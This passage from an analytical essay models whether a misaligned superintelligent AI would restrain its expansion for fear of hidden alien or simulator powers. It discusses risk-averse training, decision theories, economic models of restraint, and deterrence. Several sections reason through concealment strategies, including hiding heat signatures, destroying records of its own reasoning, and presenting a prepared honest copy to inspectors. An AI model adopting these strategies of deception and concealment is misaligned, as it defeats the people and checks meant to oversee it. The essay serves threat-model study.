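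Developers could also deliberately try to make AIs cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training them to value resources according to the formula *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), where *w* is the AI's wealth and *α* sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. If *α* is 0.01 and wealth is in dollars, an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of receiving about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe. So long as restraint left it with a few thousand dollars' worth of resources, it would decide whether to expand by comparing *p* with *q*, and *k* would hardly matter.

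This caution comes from training, though, not from the AI's intelligence. It supports building AIs that hold back, whereas the restraint argument requires them to hold back however they were built. Too much risk aversion also causes problems. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an extremely risk-averse AI would choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over cooperating for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Such an AI might grab the nearest star system at once, because it would prefer a small, certain gain to a larger one it had to wait for.

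For any easily satisfied AI, the condition for restraint reduces to *p* > *q*, so all that matters is whether holding back is safer. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that AIs with cheaply satisfied but unintended motivations would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. In the model, this is because *p* is close to zero for an AI that can hardly lose a fight with humans, while leaving humans in charge carries some risk that they will switch it off. Being easily satisfied therefore makes an AI careful around powers that could beat it, but may not restrain it around weaker ones.

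### The price of waiting

An AI might also hold back temporarily and expand once it knows more. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, some galaxies become impossible to reach each year, even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that about three galaxies are lost each year, or roughly one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. For an AI with a proportional goal, a one-year wait that completely removes a risk would therefore be justified if that risk is at least about 1 in 5 billion.

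| Length of wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Smallest risk that justifies the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 1 in 5 |

Waiting a million years would therefore sacrifice little. An AI that put the danger at 1 in 1,000 would wait that long to avoid it, even with the most resource-intensive ordinary goal, but would not give up a tenth of the universe to do so. The proportions are much the same for ships travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light or faster. Ord comes to a similar view about humanity: a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes ships faster, or a successful launch more likely, by one part in 5 billion. Bostrom tentatively thinks delays in gathering resources would matter little to the cosmic host too.

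An AI would lose far more territory by travelling slower than by starting late. The distance a ship can eventually cover is proportional to its speed, and the volume of space within that distance grows with the cube of the distance. An AI that travelled a tenth slower to look less threatening would lose 27 per cent of its potential territory, and one that travelled at a tenth of the speed would keep only a thousandth.

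The case for waiting depends on what waiting achieves. If waiting a million years removed only a tenth of the danger, the chance of danger would have to be about 1 in 500 to justify it. If waiting revealed the powers without making them any friendlier, the AI would benefit only if it could use what it learned. Suppose it would learn for certain whether any powers destroy every open expander, and could then keep a share *k* of the universe by holding back for good. Waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of such powers were above roughly 0.0002/*k*, which is about 1 in 4,500 if they would let it keep nine-tenths of the universe and 1 in 500 if they would let it keep a tenth. If they would confine it to one galaxy, an AI with a proportional goal would gain practically nothing by finding out. Simulators, or watchers who hide well, might not show themselves within a million years.

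Ord assumes an otherwise empty universe. If other civilizations are expanding, an AI that starts late also loses territory to them. Suppose the AI has neighbours on all sides who expand at the same speed and would meet it after *t* years. If it waits *T* years, the frontier moves inward by half the distance the neighbours travel in that time. Ignoring the expansion of space, the AI loses a fraction *T*/(2*t*) of its radius and about 3*T*/(2*t*) of its volume. In the grabby aliens model, the first meeting comes about 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If *t* is a billion years, the AI loses about 0.15 per cent of its territory by waiting a million years, more than seven times the loss in an empty universe. If *t* is 200 million years, it loses about 0.75 per cent, so it would wait only if it saw a danger of at least roughly 1 in 130. A rival AI on Earth could take far more territory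 than these neighbours, and much sooner.

Staying in one star system is also dangerous. Ord notes that independent settlements spread over many stars make a civilization much more robust to disasters. If the AI's chance of being destroyed by staying is more than 1 in 5 billion each year, it should expect to lose more from that danger than from galaxies moving out of reach. Few systems of any kind are that safe, but an AI could reduce the danger by spreading backups around the Solar System or sending a few hidden copies to nearby stars.

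Quiet expansion might let an AI avoid most of these losses. Ord describes how a civilization could settle galaxies at full speed but put off any activity visible from far away. In each galaxy, it would wait until light leaving that galaxy could no longer escape the region it was going to settle. Outsiders would see nothing until the civilization reached their own galaxy, although watchers already in the Solar System would see the ships leave. The civilization would lose some starlight while it waited, but stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, so the loss might be tiny if it could get energy from matter in other ways. An AI that could do this would keep nearly everything, so it would prefer quiet expansion to open expansion even if *p* were very small. This is the best prudential case for a resource-hungry AI to restrain itself, but it only gives the AI a reason to make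 its expansion less visible.

### Short horizons and rewards

An AI that cares mainly about the near future would judge this differently. Suppose it values each year 1 per cent less than the year before. A punishment that takes 1,000 years to arrive then counts for about 1/23,000 of its full weight, so even certain destruction that far in the future would hardly deter it. It would also have little reason to pursue distant galaxies, since it couldn't reach them in any time it cared about. But it might rush to take apart the nearby planets, and doing so could be highly visible and alarming.

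The problem might disappear with an even shorter time horizon. Salamon imagines an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never makes plans that take several seconds, such as escaping. But she adds that the AI might tamper with the clock if its designers used one to measure time, or try to build a time machine if they used a measure that was harder to tamper with.

An AI that cares about its own reward would behave differently depending on how the reward works. If the reward has a maximum, a small machine set permanently to that maximum could give the AI everything it wants except a guarantee that nothing will ever interfere with the machine. The AI would need few resources to get its reward, but it would be very hard to make it feel secure enough, so it might either hide or build enormous defences. If the reward is a number that can grow without limit, and more hardware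 makes it larger, the AI would always want more resources.

Backups may also be of no use to an AI like this. If it cares only about the reward this particular machine receives, it would lose everything if that machine were destroyed. The threat of retaliation against Earth could therefore deter it for as long as the machine remained there, whereas a paperclip maximizer with colonies elsewhere might hardly be affected.

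### Powers that punish weakness

So far, *q* has mostly been zero. But some powers might punish restraint. A conqueror could seize whatever the AI left undefended, simulators could switch off a world where little happened, and a community that allocated votes by energy could ignore an AI that had collected little. Miller and Turchin suggest that simulators tend to preserve worlds with interesting developments. They are discussing messages to aliens, but such simulators might also preserve a world where an AI settles the galaxy.

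Suppose again that restraint leaves the AI 90 per cent of its resources, and that open expansion has a 15 per cent chance of getting it destroyed. For an AI with a proportional goal, expansion is worth 0.85 and safe restraint is worth 0.90, so it holds back. If restraint carries a 10 per cent risk of destruction, its value falls to 0.81 and the AI expands. An AI satisfied with one galaxy would still hold back, since 10 per cent is less than 15, but it would expand if the risk of restraint rose to 20 per cent.

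Suppose an AI's goal is better served by having more resources. If it thinks cosmic powers are as likely to punish restraint as expansion, the two risks cancel out, and it will expand to gain the resources. An AI that knows nothing about the powers' preferences might regard the two as equally likely, so ignorance alone won't make an AI with this kind of goal hold back.

The two possibilities may not be equally likely. A power that already claims territory has a motive to stop newcomers from taking it. A conqueror would probably attack anyone in reach, and a few thousand years of expansion would do little to help an AI fight off a civilization millions of years older. Expansion would help mainly against rivals of about the AI's own age, and the grabby aliens model suggests those are far away. If so, the danger from aliens comes mostly from the AI's own expansion. It is much harder to draw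 a similar conclusion about simulators, because they don't need territory in the world they run.

### Three theories of rational choice

In the model, the AI follows causal decision theory, so it considers only the effects of its actions. Such an agent holds back if it expects someone to notice its expansion and attack. It ignores powers that can never affect it or anything it cares about, and it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about other agents.

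Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it will take, given what that would imply about the world. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running, so the choice also determines what any agents that run it will do.

The difference matters if an AI expects to meet another young AI that reasons the same way. Each can hold back or expand openly. The table shows what the first AI gets, with numbers chosen for illustration.

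| | The other holds back | The other expands |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It expands | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Causal decision theory recommends expansion, because expanding gives the AI a higher payoff whatever the other AI does. Under functional decision theory, if both AIs run the same procedure, they get 0.5 each by holding back or 0.3 each by expanding, so the AI holds back. Evidential decision theory also recommends holding back if the AI thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to act as it does. But it could also favour expansion if the AI believed that ruthless AIs usually survive, because expanding would be evidence that it is one of them.

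This is a promising argument for restraint between equals, but a weaker one for restraint toward cosmic powers, because an old civilization deciding whether to crush a newcomer faces a different choice from the newcomer's. The two decisions might still be linked if the old civilization was once a newcomer itself and reasons about how the strong should treat the weak in general. An AI could then accept limits now as its part in a policy that would have benefited it at other times. But it would have to believe that the powers think this way, and it would have few ways to check.

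The AI's decision theory also determines whether powers out of physical reach can deter it. They could influence it only indirectly, as Bostrom describes, through predictions of what it will do. An AI following functional decision theory could have reason to hold back because of these predictions. One following causal decision theory would ignore them, because its action can't change a prediction already made. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and a misaligned AI might follow any of them.

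People have also used these theories to argue that a misaligned AI would keep humans alive. They reason that some future power might judge the AI by how it treated its makers, that killing them is irreversible, and that sparing them would take few resources. The argument is strongest under functional decision theory, because an AI that wants other AIs to be trustworthy has a reason to act as it hopes they will. Under causal decision theory, the argument works only if the AI expects its treatment of humans to affect how others treat it.

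But an AI would give up far less by sparing humans than by limiting its expansion. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If an AI with a proportional goal left the entire Solar System to humans, it would lose at most about one part in 10²¹, so avoiding even an extremely small danger could justify the loss. The same AI might carefully preserve humanity and still take every other star it could reach, which would give watchers who objected to its taking territory no reason to be satisfied.

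### An economic model of self-restraint

Economists have long studied what stops the strong from robbing the weak. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies their ideas to a misaligned AI that needs zinc for its paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. Humans own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal.

In the first version of the model, humans can punish theft. The AI prefers stealing unpunished to trading, and trading to being punished for stealing. Humans punish only if doing so would harm them less than the theft would. In that case, the AI foresees the punishment and trades.

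Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish and looks for other limits on what it takes:

- **Competition.** If humans can take part of their zinc production to the territory of a rival AI, the local AI has a reason to take only some of the zinc, so that they stay.
- **A stake in future output.** A single dominant AI may tax humans instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.
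- **Trading on credit.** An AI with only one chance to take anything may have to pay in advance, because humans can threaten to produce no more than they need to live.

In the first two cases, the AI chooses between taking everything, which brings *S* now and *s* in each later period, and taking a moderate amount, which brings *T* in every period. It limits itself if *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where *δ* is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If *S* is 10, *s* is 1 and *T* is 4, *δ* has to be at least two-thirds. In the credit case, the AI pays in advance if it is patient enough to prefer the delayed trade to ignoring humans. Thompson concludes that the AI takes everything only if it is impatient and humans can't punish it or leave.

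Most of this doesn't carry over to cosmic powers, because the AI would then be the weaker party. In the later versions of the model, the AI is the strongest party and restrains itself to benefit from what weaker producers will make. Empty star systems produce nothing for an AI that leaves them alone. They also can't move to a rival or refuse to work, so the AI would still have them later if it took them now. Patience therefore gives the AI little reason to leave unclaimed stars alone, even though it protects humans in the model.

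Only the version with punishment includes someone who could hurt the AI, and in that version the AI knows that the punisher exists, what it will punish and how severely. An AI that is unsure of these things has to multiply the punishment by the chance of receiving it. Suppose unpunished theft is worth 1, trade 0.9 and punished theft 0. The AI then trades only if it thinks punishment is more than 10 per cent likely, the same threshold as for open expansion with a proportional goal. The powers would also have to find punishment worthwhile. Thompson compares humans who put up with small thefts to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An old civilization might likewise ignore an AI that took a few unclaimed stars, and if the AI expected to be ignored, it would take them.

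The powers might behave like the stronger party in the model. If an AI from Earth could produce something they wanted, they might prefer taxing it to destroying it. That would make expansion less dangerous and give the AI less reason to hold back. But it isn't clear what they would want. Thompson assumes that even a superintelligence would leave some tasks to humans because its own time is better spent elsewhere, but a civilization that can build as many machines as it likes might not need anyone else's work.

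Thompson also expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI could live a long time without caring about the distant future. For example, an AI built to maximize this year's output could last a million years and care about next year only as a means to that output.

### Broadcasting a warning

If an AI is too confident that nobody is watching, humans might try to make it less sure. Miller and Turchin propose a broadcast partly for this purpose. It would warn possible listeners that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and tell them never to run code or build machines from Earth's signals until they have verified who controls the planet. Otherwise, a misaligned AI might spread at the speed of light by transmitting a harmful program for others to run. The message would also ask listeners to treat an AI better if it had treated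 its creators well, and promise that humans would treat the listeners' AIs the same way.

Miller and Turchin suggest aiming the warning at distant targets first, such as groups of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Aliens near the Sun probably know about Earth already, whereas distant ones would have longer to prepare. If an AI couldn't spread by signal and had to send a ship at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would reach Andromeda about 280,000 years before the ship.

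A distant target would also keep the AI in doubt for longer, since a reply would take 5 million years to arrive. The AI would lose about 0.1 per cent of its reachable galaxies by waiting that long, so with a proportional goal it would wait only if it thought this would remove a danger greater than about 1 in 1,000. If no reply came, the danger could still exist.

The proposal adapts the "dark forest" idea, in which civilizations stay silent for fear that others will find and attack them. In Miller and Turchin's "reverse dark forest", civilizations stay silent to keep misaligned AIs uncertain about whether anyone is there. Because a silent galaxy would look exactly like an empty one, an AI has to allow for the possibility that someone is listening. But the silence also gives it no evidence of listeners, so it will be deterred only if it already thinks they are fairly likely.

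Commenters on the post doubted that anyone could pick up the signal. One asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would have to be, and how big a target humans could hit for $50 million. Turchin answered that the more distant civilizations that matter would be more advanced and have larger receivers, but he gave no calculation. Another commenter objected that the warning would help only aliens about as advanced as humans, a stage that might last a couple of centuries. Miller accepted that the chance of reaching anyone at the right moment was extremely low, but thought the possible benefit justified the small cost.

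The broadcast could also do harm. It might invite an attack, though Miller and Turchin reply that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to attack probably already knows about the planet. The broadcast might also give aliens the idea of building their own AI. And if humans did build an aligned AI, the warning might make listeners distrust it.

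The broadcast's effect on the misaligned AI is uncertain too. A superintelligence would know that the humans who sent the message had no evidence of listeners, so the message should not persuade it that listeners exist. But the message could change how any listeners would behave. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone receives the warning, and a one in two chance that a recipient would destroy an expanding AI because of it. The broadcast then raises *p* by 0.05 percentage points. That could persuade an easily satisfied AI to hold back. It could also persuade a hungry AI to wait a million years if waiting would remove the danger, but not to give up a tenth of the universe.

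The risk of provoking cosmic powers could instead make the AI hurry, as one commenter suggested. If listeners use the delay to build defences, expansion becomes more dangerous the longer the AI waits, so its best chance is to leave at once.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. It warns that an AI modelling an alien civilization in enough detail might create and mistreat conscious beings inside the model, and that modelling a dangerous mind carries its own risks. The broadcast conflicts with this advice because it is meant to become part of the AI's training data and make it think about aliens more. An AI built on Arbital's advice would avoid the dangers of modelling aliens, but fear of cosmic powers could not restrain it if it ever began to expand.

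## Checking whether restraint would satisfy the powers

An AI that decides restraint serves its goals might still choose the wrong kind, because it would set its limits by guessing what cosmic powers object to. They might also want assurance that its good behaviour will last.

### What might provoke a strike

Visible expansion is the easiest provocation for an AI to avoid, because it can stay at home or try to spread unseen. Even a power that doesn't feel threatened by the AI might object to visible expansion. Kent points out that a species trying to stay hidden might destroy a conspicuous neighbour that could draw predators to the area.

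The AI might also take something that already has an owner, because a power that lives quietly may not mark its claims. A star system that looks empty could be a nature reserve or someone's home. Sending a probe to check is risky too. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, applies the lessons of nuclear deterrence to interstellar war, and calculates that a 1,000-kilogram probe at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT. That is about half the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons. Korhonen imagines a human probe accidentally damaging a civilization that had kept silent out of fear. The civilization mistakes this for an attack and strikes back to stop it. An AI could send smaller and slower probes, but its neighbours would still have to guess what they were for.

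Some powers might punish an AI for harming beings they care about. The AI could spare humans while giving up almost nothing, as the previous section showed, but the powers might also care about microbes on a distant moon, or about conscious minds running inside the AI's own computers. If the AI's goal required enormous numbers of such minds to suffer, not provoking the powers could mean giving up most of that goal.

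Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that other AIs would mind what happened to humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI that takes human property to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody concludes from this that he would rob his neighbours. If the powers see humans as we see hens, an AI would not provoke them by mistreating us or impress them by treating us well.

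An AI cannot hide bad intentions from a power that can read its mind, and good conduct may not make up for them. If it doesn't, the AI could avoid provoking the power only by changing its goals or binding itself in a way the power could check.

Finally, a power might strike because the AI had become able to do harm. A superintelligence could avoid this only by giving up the abilities that make it superintelligent. Korhonen thinks the civilizations most likely to react like this are those confined to one star system, because a single successful attack could wipe them out. A civilization spread over thousands of stars has less to fear from a newcomer. Though vulnerable itself, a single-system civilization could still destroy an AI that had not yet left home.

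### Forms of restraint

No single kind of restraint avoids all of these provocations.

| Form of restraint | What it would help to avoid | What could still provoke a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Staying home | Taking claimed territory, sending probes near others | The AI's abilities, its goals, its treatment of humans |
| Delay | The same, while the delay lasts | Growing abilities, and the expansion that follows |
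| Slow expansion | Some of the fear of sudden attack | Taking claimed resources |
| Quiet expansion | Attention from far away | Taking claimed resources, being caught hiding |
| A negotiated share | Taking more than the powers allow | Doubt that the AI will keep its word |

Staying in the Solar System would satisfy a power that cares only about territory. It would do less to satisfy one that fears attack, because an AI could become extremely dangerous without leaving. The Sun gives off enough energy each second to accelerate about 27 million of Korhonen's probes to half the speed of light, if none of it were wasted. A power that fears attack might therefore want limits on what the AI builds at home as well as on where it goes.

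Delay gives the powers time to study the AI and make their wishes known. But it also gives the AI time to grow stronger, so a power that already distrusts it might see the delay as preparation.

Slow expansion would give neighbours more warning. If a civilization 200 light years away sees a ship set out towards it at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the ship arrives about two years later. At half the speed of light the warning lasts 200 years, and at a tenth it lasts 1,800. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which a ship travels so fast that a year's journey takes less than an hour on board and its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. Civilizations facing such sudden threats would have a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes to destroy potential enemies before they become dangerous, which the paper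 calls the Berserker hypothesis.

Travelling more slowly may therefore be one of the best ways to look less threatening, but a resource-hungry AI would lose far more territory by slowing down than by starting late. It would rather wait and then travel fast, which would reassure its neighbours far less.

A negotiated share could suit both the AI and the cosmic powers. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms might let each citizen use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, however odd. But the norms would set a limit for everyone on how hard a citizen may push for more. An AI with a proportional goal would accept a large enough share if it believed that the powers existed and would honor the agreement.

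To negotiate, though, the AI has to reveal itself. If the nearest power is 200 light years away, each offer and reply takes 400 years, and the AI may change greatly in that time. A weak AI might promise to take only one galaxy, then have a strong reason to renegotiate once it could defend ten. A power that foresaw this might prefer to strike while the AI was still weak, even if both sides would gain from an agreement the AI could be trusted to keep.

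### What can be hidden

Thermodynamics limits how well an AI can hide its energy use. A machine that runs on starlight eventually turns almost all of that energy into heat, which it has to radiate away unless it stores it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, points out that a project to harvest a star's light would leave this heat signature whatever its design. The best-known example of such a project is a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star.

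An AI could make its heat harder to see by spreading it out. A sphere the size of Earth's orbit that caught all the Sun's light would settle at about 120 °C and glow in the infrared. An object's radiation per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so cooling the outer surface to 30 degrees above absolute zero would require a sphere about 170 times as wide. The larger sphere would give off the same amount of energy, but at longer wavelengths. An AI could also direct its heat away from likely observers, but it would have to know where they were.

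Smaller projects are much easier to hide. Taking an Earth-sized planet apart requires at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Spread over 1,000 years, the work would use about 0.002 per cent of the Sun's output. A few dormant probes in another star system would need far less.

Human searches suggest how much alien technology could go unnoticed. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes an earlier survey of about 100,000 extended sources that could set limits only on galaxies where technology intercepted at least 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight, because ordinary dusty galaxies look too similar below that level. Searches for Dyson spheres around single stars have the same problem. According to *Project Hephaistos* (2026), a survey reaching about 16,000 light years put only weak limits on partial spheres, because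 young stars wrapped in dust also give off extra infrared light. Another paper in the *Project Hephaistos* series examines sources from a search that found seven stars whose infrared light could come from Dyson spheres, and describes such signals as ambiguous. Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?*, stresses that dusty background galaxies could be mistaken for Dyson spheres, and adds that anyone able to build such a structure could probably mask it from us.

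This should not reassure an AI much, since it would be hiding from observers far better equipped than humans. They might also have probes nearby, where a small heat source is much easier to notice. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a mathematical study of whether to attack a newly found neighbour, assumes that anything able to do harm takes up space and is always warmer than absolute zero. It can therefore be detected, though it might not be.

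An AI can thus hold a large territory quietly more easily than it can use one. An AI that wants to own stars, or to save their matter for later, can stay quiet and still get nearly everything it wants, but staying quiet would be a real sacrifice for one whose goal requires vast amounts of computing now.

### Hiding and complying

An AI that expands in secret is being cautious, but if the powers forbid taking unclaimed stars, it is still breaking their rule. Secret expansion complies only if the powers object just to visible expansion, as Kent's nervous neighbours might.

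Hiding also fails against watchers who are already here, as in Vinding's model of quiet expansionists. They could have followed the AI's development from the beginning and would see its first probes leave. An AI that took this possibility seriously would gain little from cooling its machines to avoid detection by distant telescopes. The warning broadcast that Miller and Turchin propose would also make hiding harder, because distant listeners would know to look for a hidden AI.

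Being caught hiding could be worse for the AI than expanding openly. Suppose the powers notice every open expander and destroy half of them, but destroy nine out of ten of those they catch hiding. Hiding is then safer only if the chance of being caught is below about 56 per cent. If the chance of discovery were one in a million each year, the cumulative chance would exceed that threshold after about 800,000 years, and an AI settling other galaxies would have to stay hidden for much longer. It could reveal itself before then, but it would have to explain the territory it had already taken.

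A superintelligence that expands in secret might still do well if the powers are far away and forgiving, or if it grows strong enough to defend itself before they find it. The second possibility gives the powers a reason to punish concealment severely.

### Powers that judge character

Bostrom suggests that the powers might judge how the AI reached its decision as well as what it does. He writes that a newcomer should approach the cosmic host with humility and goodwill, that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". An AI that calculates the smallest concession it can get away with is reasoning in the way he warns against, so it could follow every rule and still fail to satisfy the powers.

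Bostrom also imagines an AI so fully aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. An AI acting from prudence alone would do that only if it expected something worse if it refused. But the host might accept much less than full alignment. Bostrom thinks a decent and cooperative AI could be welcome as a trading partner and could help keep order, whereas a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome.

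If the powers care about character and can tell real cooperation from pretence, a self-interested AI may have a reason to become truly cooperative. This argument might be called cosmic auditability. The AI expects to meet stronger powers one day, and expects them to examine its past and perhaps its mind. Its past will be hard to erase, because someone 1,000 light years away will see today's Earth in 1,000 years, and the AI cannot retrieve that light. A false history would have to match the light and every trace left in the Solar System, so it might be easier to behave well from the start.

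How much the AI would give up depends on how likely it thinks an audit is, and a resource-hungry AI would give up very little for an unlikely one. It might also destroy any evidence that light had not already carried into space, such as records of its own reasoning. It would prefer to put off changing its goals until it knew that the auditors existed, since the change would be wasted if no audit happened. Any auditors who came would then find that it had waited for evidence of them before deciding whether to change.

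The powers would learn little from good deeds that require almost no sacrifice. Suppose they think an unknown AI is as likely to be ruthless as cooperative. If every cooperative AI spares its makers, and nine out of ten ruthless ones do too because it takes almost no resources, then learning that an AI spared its makers raises the chance that it is cooperative only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Leaving a hundred galaxies untouched when nobody seemed to be watching would be much better evidence because few ruthless AIs would do it, but a misaligned AI is unlikely to do it for the same reason.

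### Inspecting minds

Direct inspection could settle the question more quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs might come to trust each other by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy, or jointly overseeing the building of a third AI that represents the interests of both. They think humans would be left out, because humans could neither design a trustworthy mind nor tell an honest proposal from a trick.

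An AI might be able to make a binding promise by rewriting its goals so that it would keep to an agreed share even when nobody could punish it for taking more. A resource-hungry AI could accept this if the share was worth more to it than the chance of getting everything. The powers would then have no reason to care that it had agreed out of self-interest, since its new goals would persist even when it no longer feared punishment.

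One reply is that inspection is dangerous when one side is much stronger. An AI that opens its mind reveals its abilities, plans and any weaknesses, and it would have to do so before it knew whether the other side was honest. An older power might show it a mind built to look trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would find humans easy to fool, and a much older mind could find the AI just as easy to fool.

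The restraint argument requires the powers to trust the AI, but the AI needs to trust them only enough to submit to inspection. The AI might have no choice, since a stronger power could seize one of its machines and examine it without permission. Refusing an inspection could also look like guilt. The greater problem is that examining one copy of the AI would not show the powers what any other copies intended. The AI might have copies elsewhere with different goals, or might have prepared an honest copy for the inspectors to find.

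Inspection may also reveal an AI that obeys only out of fear. That might be enough for powers that judge the AI by its conduct and expect to remain stronger and keep watching it. It may not be enough for powers that expect the AI to catch up with them or travel beyond their reach, because they worry about how it will act once they can no longer punish it.

### Powers that strike first

If a power attacks as soon as an AI is able to become dangerous, showing restraint after that will not prevent the attack.

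Korhonen gives a reason to think such powers are not very close. A hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to place automated guards around most stars, and it would be foolish to wait until its victims had advanced technology. Our survival is some evidence against such guards. It is weaker evidence against guards that tolerate biological life and destroy only AIs, because Earth has not yet produced an AI that can travel to other stars.

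An attacker might also hold back out of fear. In Korhonen's model, an attack goes unpunished only if the attacker finds all the important targets, hits them hard enough, and permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and if no other civilization is ready to strike the attacker in response. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each condition, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 per cent, leaving an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment. At 90 per cent each, the chance of punishment is 34 per cent.

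Korhonen uses the Cold War to judge whether this is enough to deter. Some analysts think the threat of losing ten cities would deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities held about 8 per cent of the country's population, so Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything might deter an advanced civilization. An attacker would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each of the four conditions to bring the chance of punishment below 1 per cent.

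These figures probably overstate the danger to the attacker. In the model, every survivor retaliates successfully, though Korhonen admits that survivors might lack the means or prefer to stay hidden. If only one failed attack in ten led to serious punishment, the 18.5 per cent figure would fall below 2 per cent. The comparison with nuclear powers is also loose, since a civilization spread across many stars could lose a few planets without losing 8 per cent of what it values.

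Distance makes the attacker's task harder. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average, and an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. An AI could change a great deal in that time. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could by then be up to 40 light years from Earth, and the attackers would have to find all of them. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 human survivors growing by 1 per cent a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, but either period would be a short respite on cosmic timescales. A surviving AI that could copy itself might recover within decades.

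The attacker also risks being tricked or seen. A weak-looking newcomer could be bait that an advanced civilization uses to draw aggressive neighbours into the open. Kent notes that even a stealthy conquest leaves a clue, because a conspicuous planet suddenly goes quiet. The attacker could make it look as if its victims had destroyed themselves, but this would become less believable each time it happened in the same region.

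Dam makes the point about unseen witnesses more exact with a model in which an agent that wants to survive has found a neighbour and can attack it, cooperate with it or do neither. The agent can never be sure that it knows everyone nearby, but ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assume that it knows them all.

In one example, the neighbour is known to be hostile. Over three steps, the agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it attacks and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.72 from attacking. But unseen agents could help or attack it depending on what it does, which could make doing nothing better by almost 0.9 steps. Attacking is therefore the better choice, whatever the agent believes about how unseen agents would act, only if the chance that they act is at most 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 44.5 per cent. Above that, some of those beliefs favour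 doing nothing. Over 201 steps, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

The limit is also lower when the neighbour may be harmless, so the agent has less reason to attack a newcomer with unclear intentions than a known enemy. Suppose the agent thinks the neighbour has only a 10 per cent chance of being hostile and will otherwise do nothing. Attacking then gains 0.072 steps on average, and the limit over three steps drops to about 7 per cent.

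Dam does not conclude that powers should hold back, because the same uncertainty weakens the case for cooperating or doing nothing. Unseen agents can even make attacking safer. In another example, attacking reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which strikes at once but has only a one in ten chance of destroying it. This makes a much stronger enemy slightly less likely to find the agent still there, which is enough for the stronger enemy to use its only attack elsewhere. On average, the agent is still present at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it attacks and 1.97 if it does nothing.

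Deterrence works best between powers that can hurt each other. A power far beyond the AI's reach would not fear retaliation, and Korhonen assumes it would have little reason to attack, since destroying a harmless species would not make it any safer. That is reassuring only if the power's motive is security. A power enforcing a rule, or expecting the AI to catch up one day, could attack without much risk.

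An AI could make weaker attackers hesitate by hiding copies of itself around many stars, but spreading those copies could provoke powers that claim the territory.

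## Checking whether the AI could carry restraint out

Holding back works only if nothing on Earth launches a probe for as long as the cosmic powers care about expansion. Watchers many light years away may be unable to tell which of Earth's machines sent a probe, or may not care. A superintelligence could launch nothing itself and still be punished for an expansion begun by a cruder system, a rival or one of its own copies.

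### The price of a launch

The less energy a launch takes, the more agents have to refrain. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilization with collectors around its star could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the star's output. A faction with a millionth of that output could collect enough energy for the same project in about 700 years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a consensus against expansion would not be enough once launches took so little energy, because splinter groups could leave anyway. The majority might then expand too, just to deny them the territory.

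An AI still on Earth has no such collectors, but its first probe could also need little energy. On Ivliev's estimate of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, a large power station could supply enough energy in about half a day to accelerate a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light. The hard part is designing a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid, which nobody has done. Anyone who obtained a working design would have most of what they needed, so restraint is easiest to enforce before the design exists.

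### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

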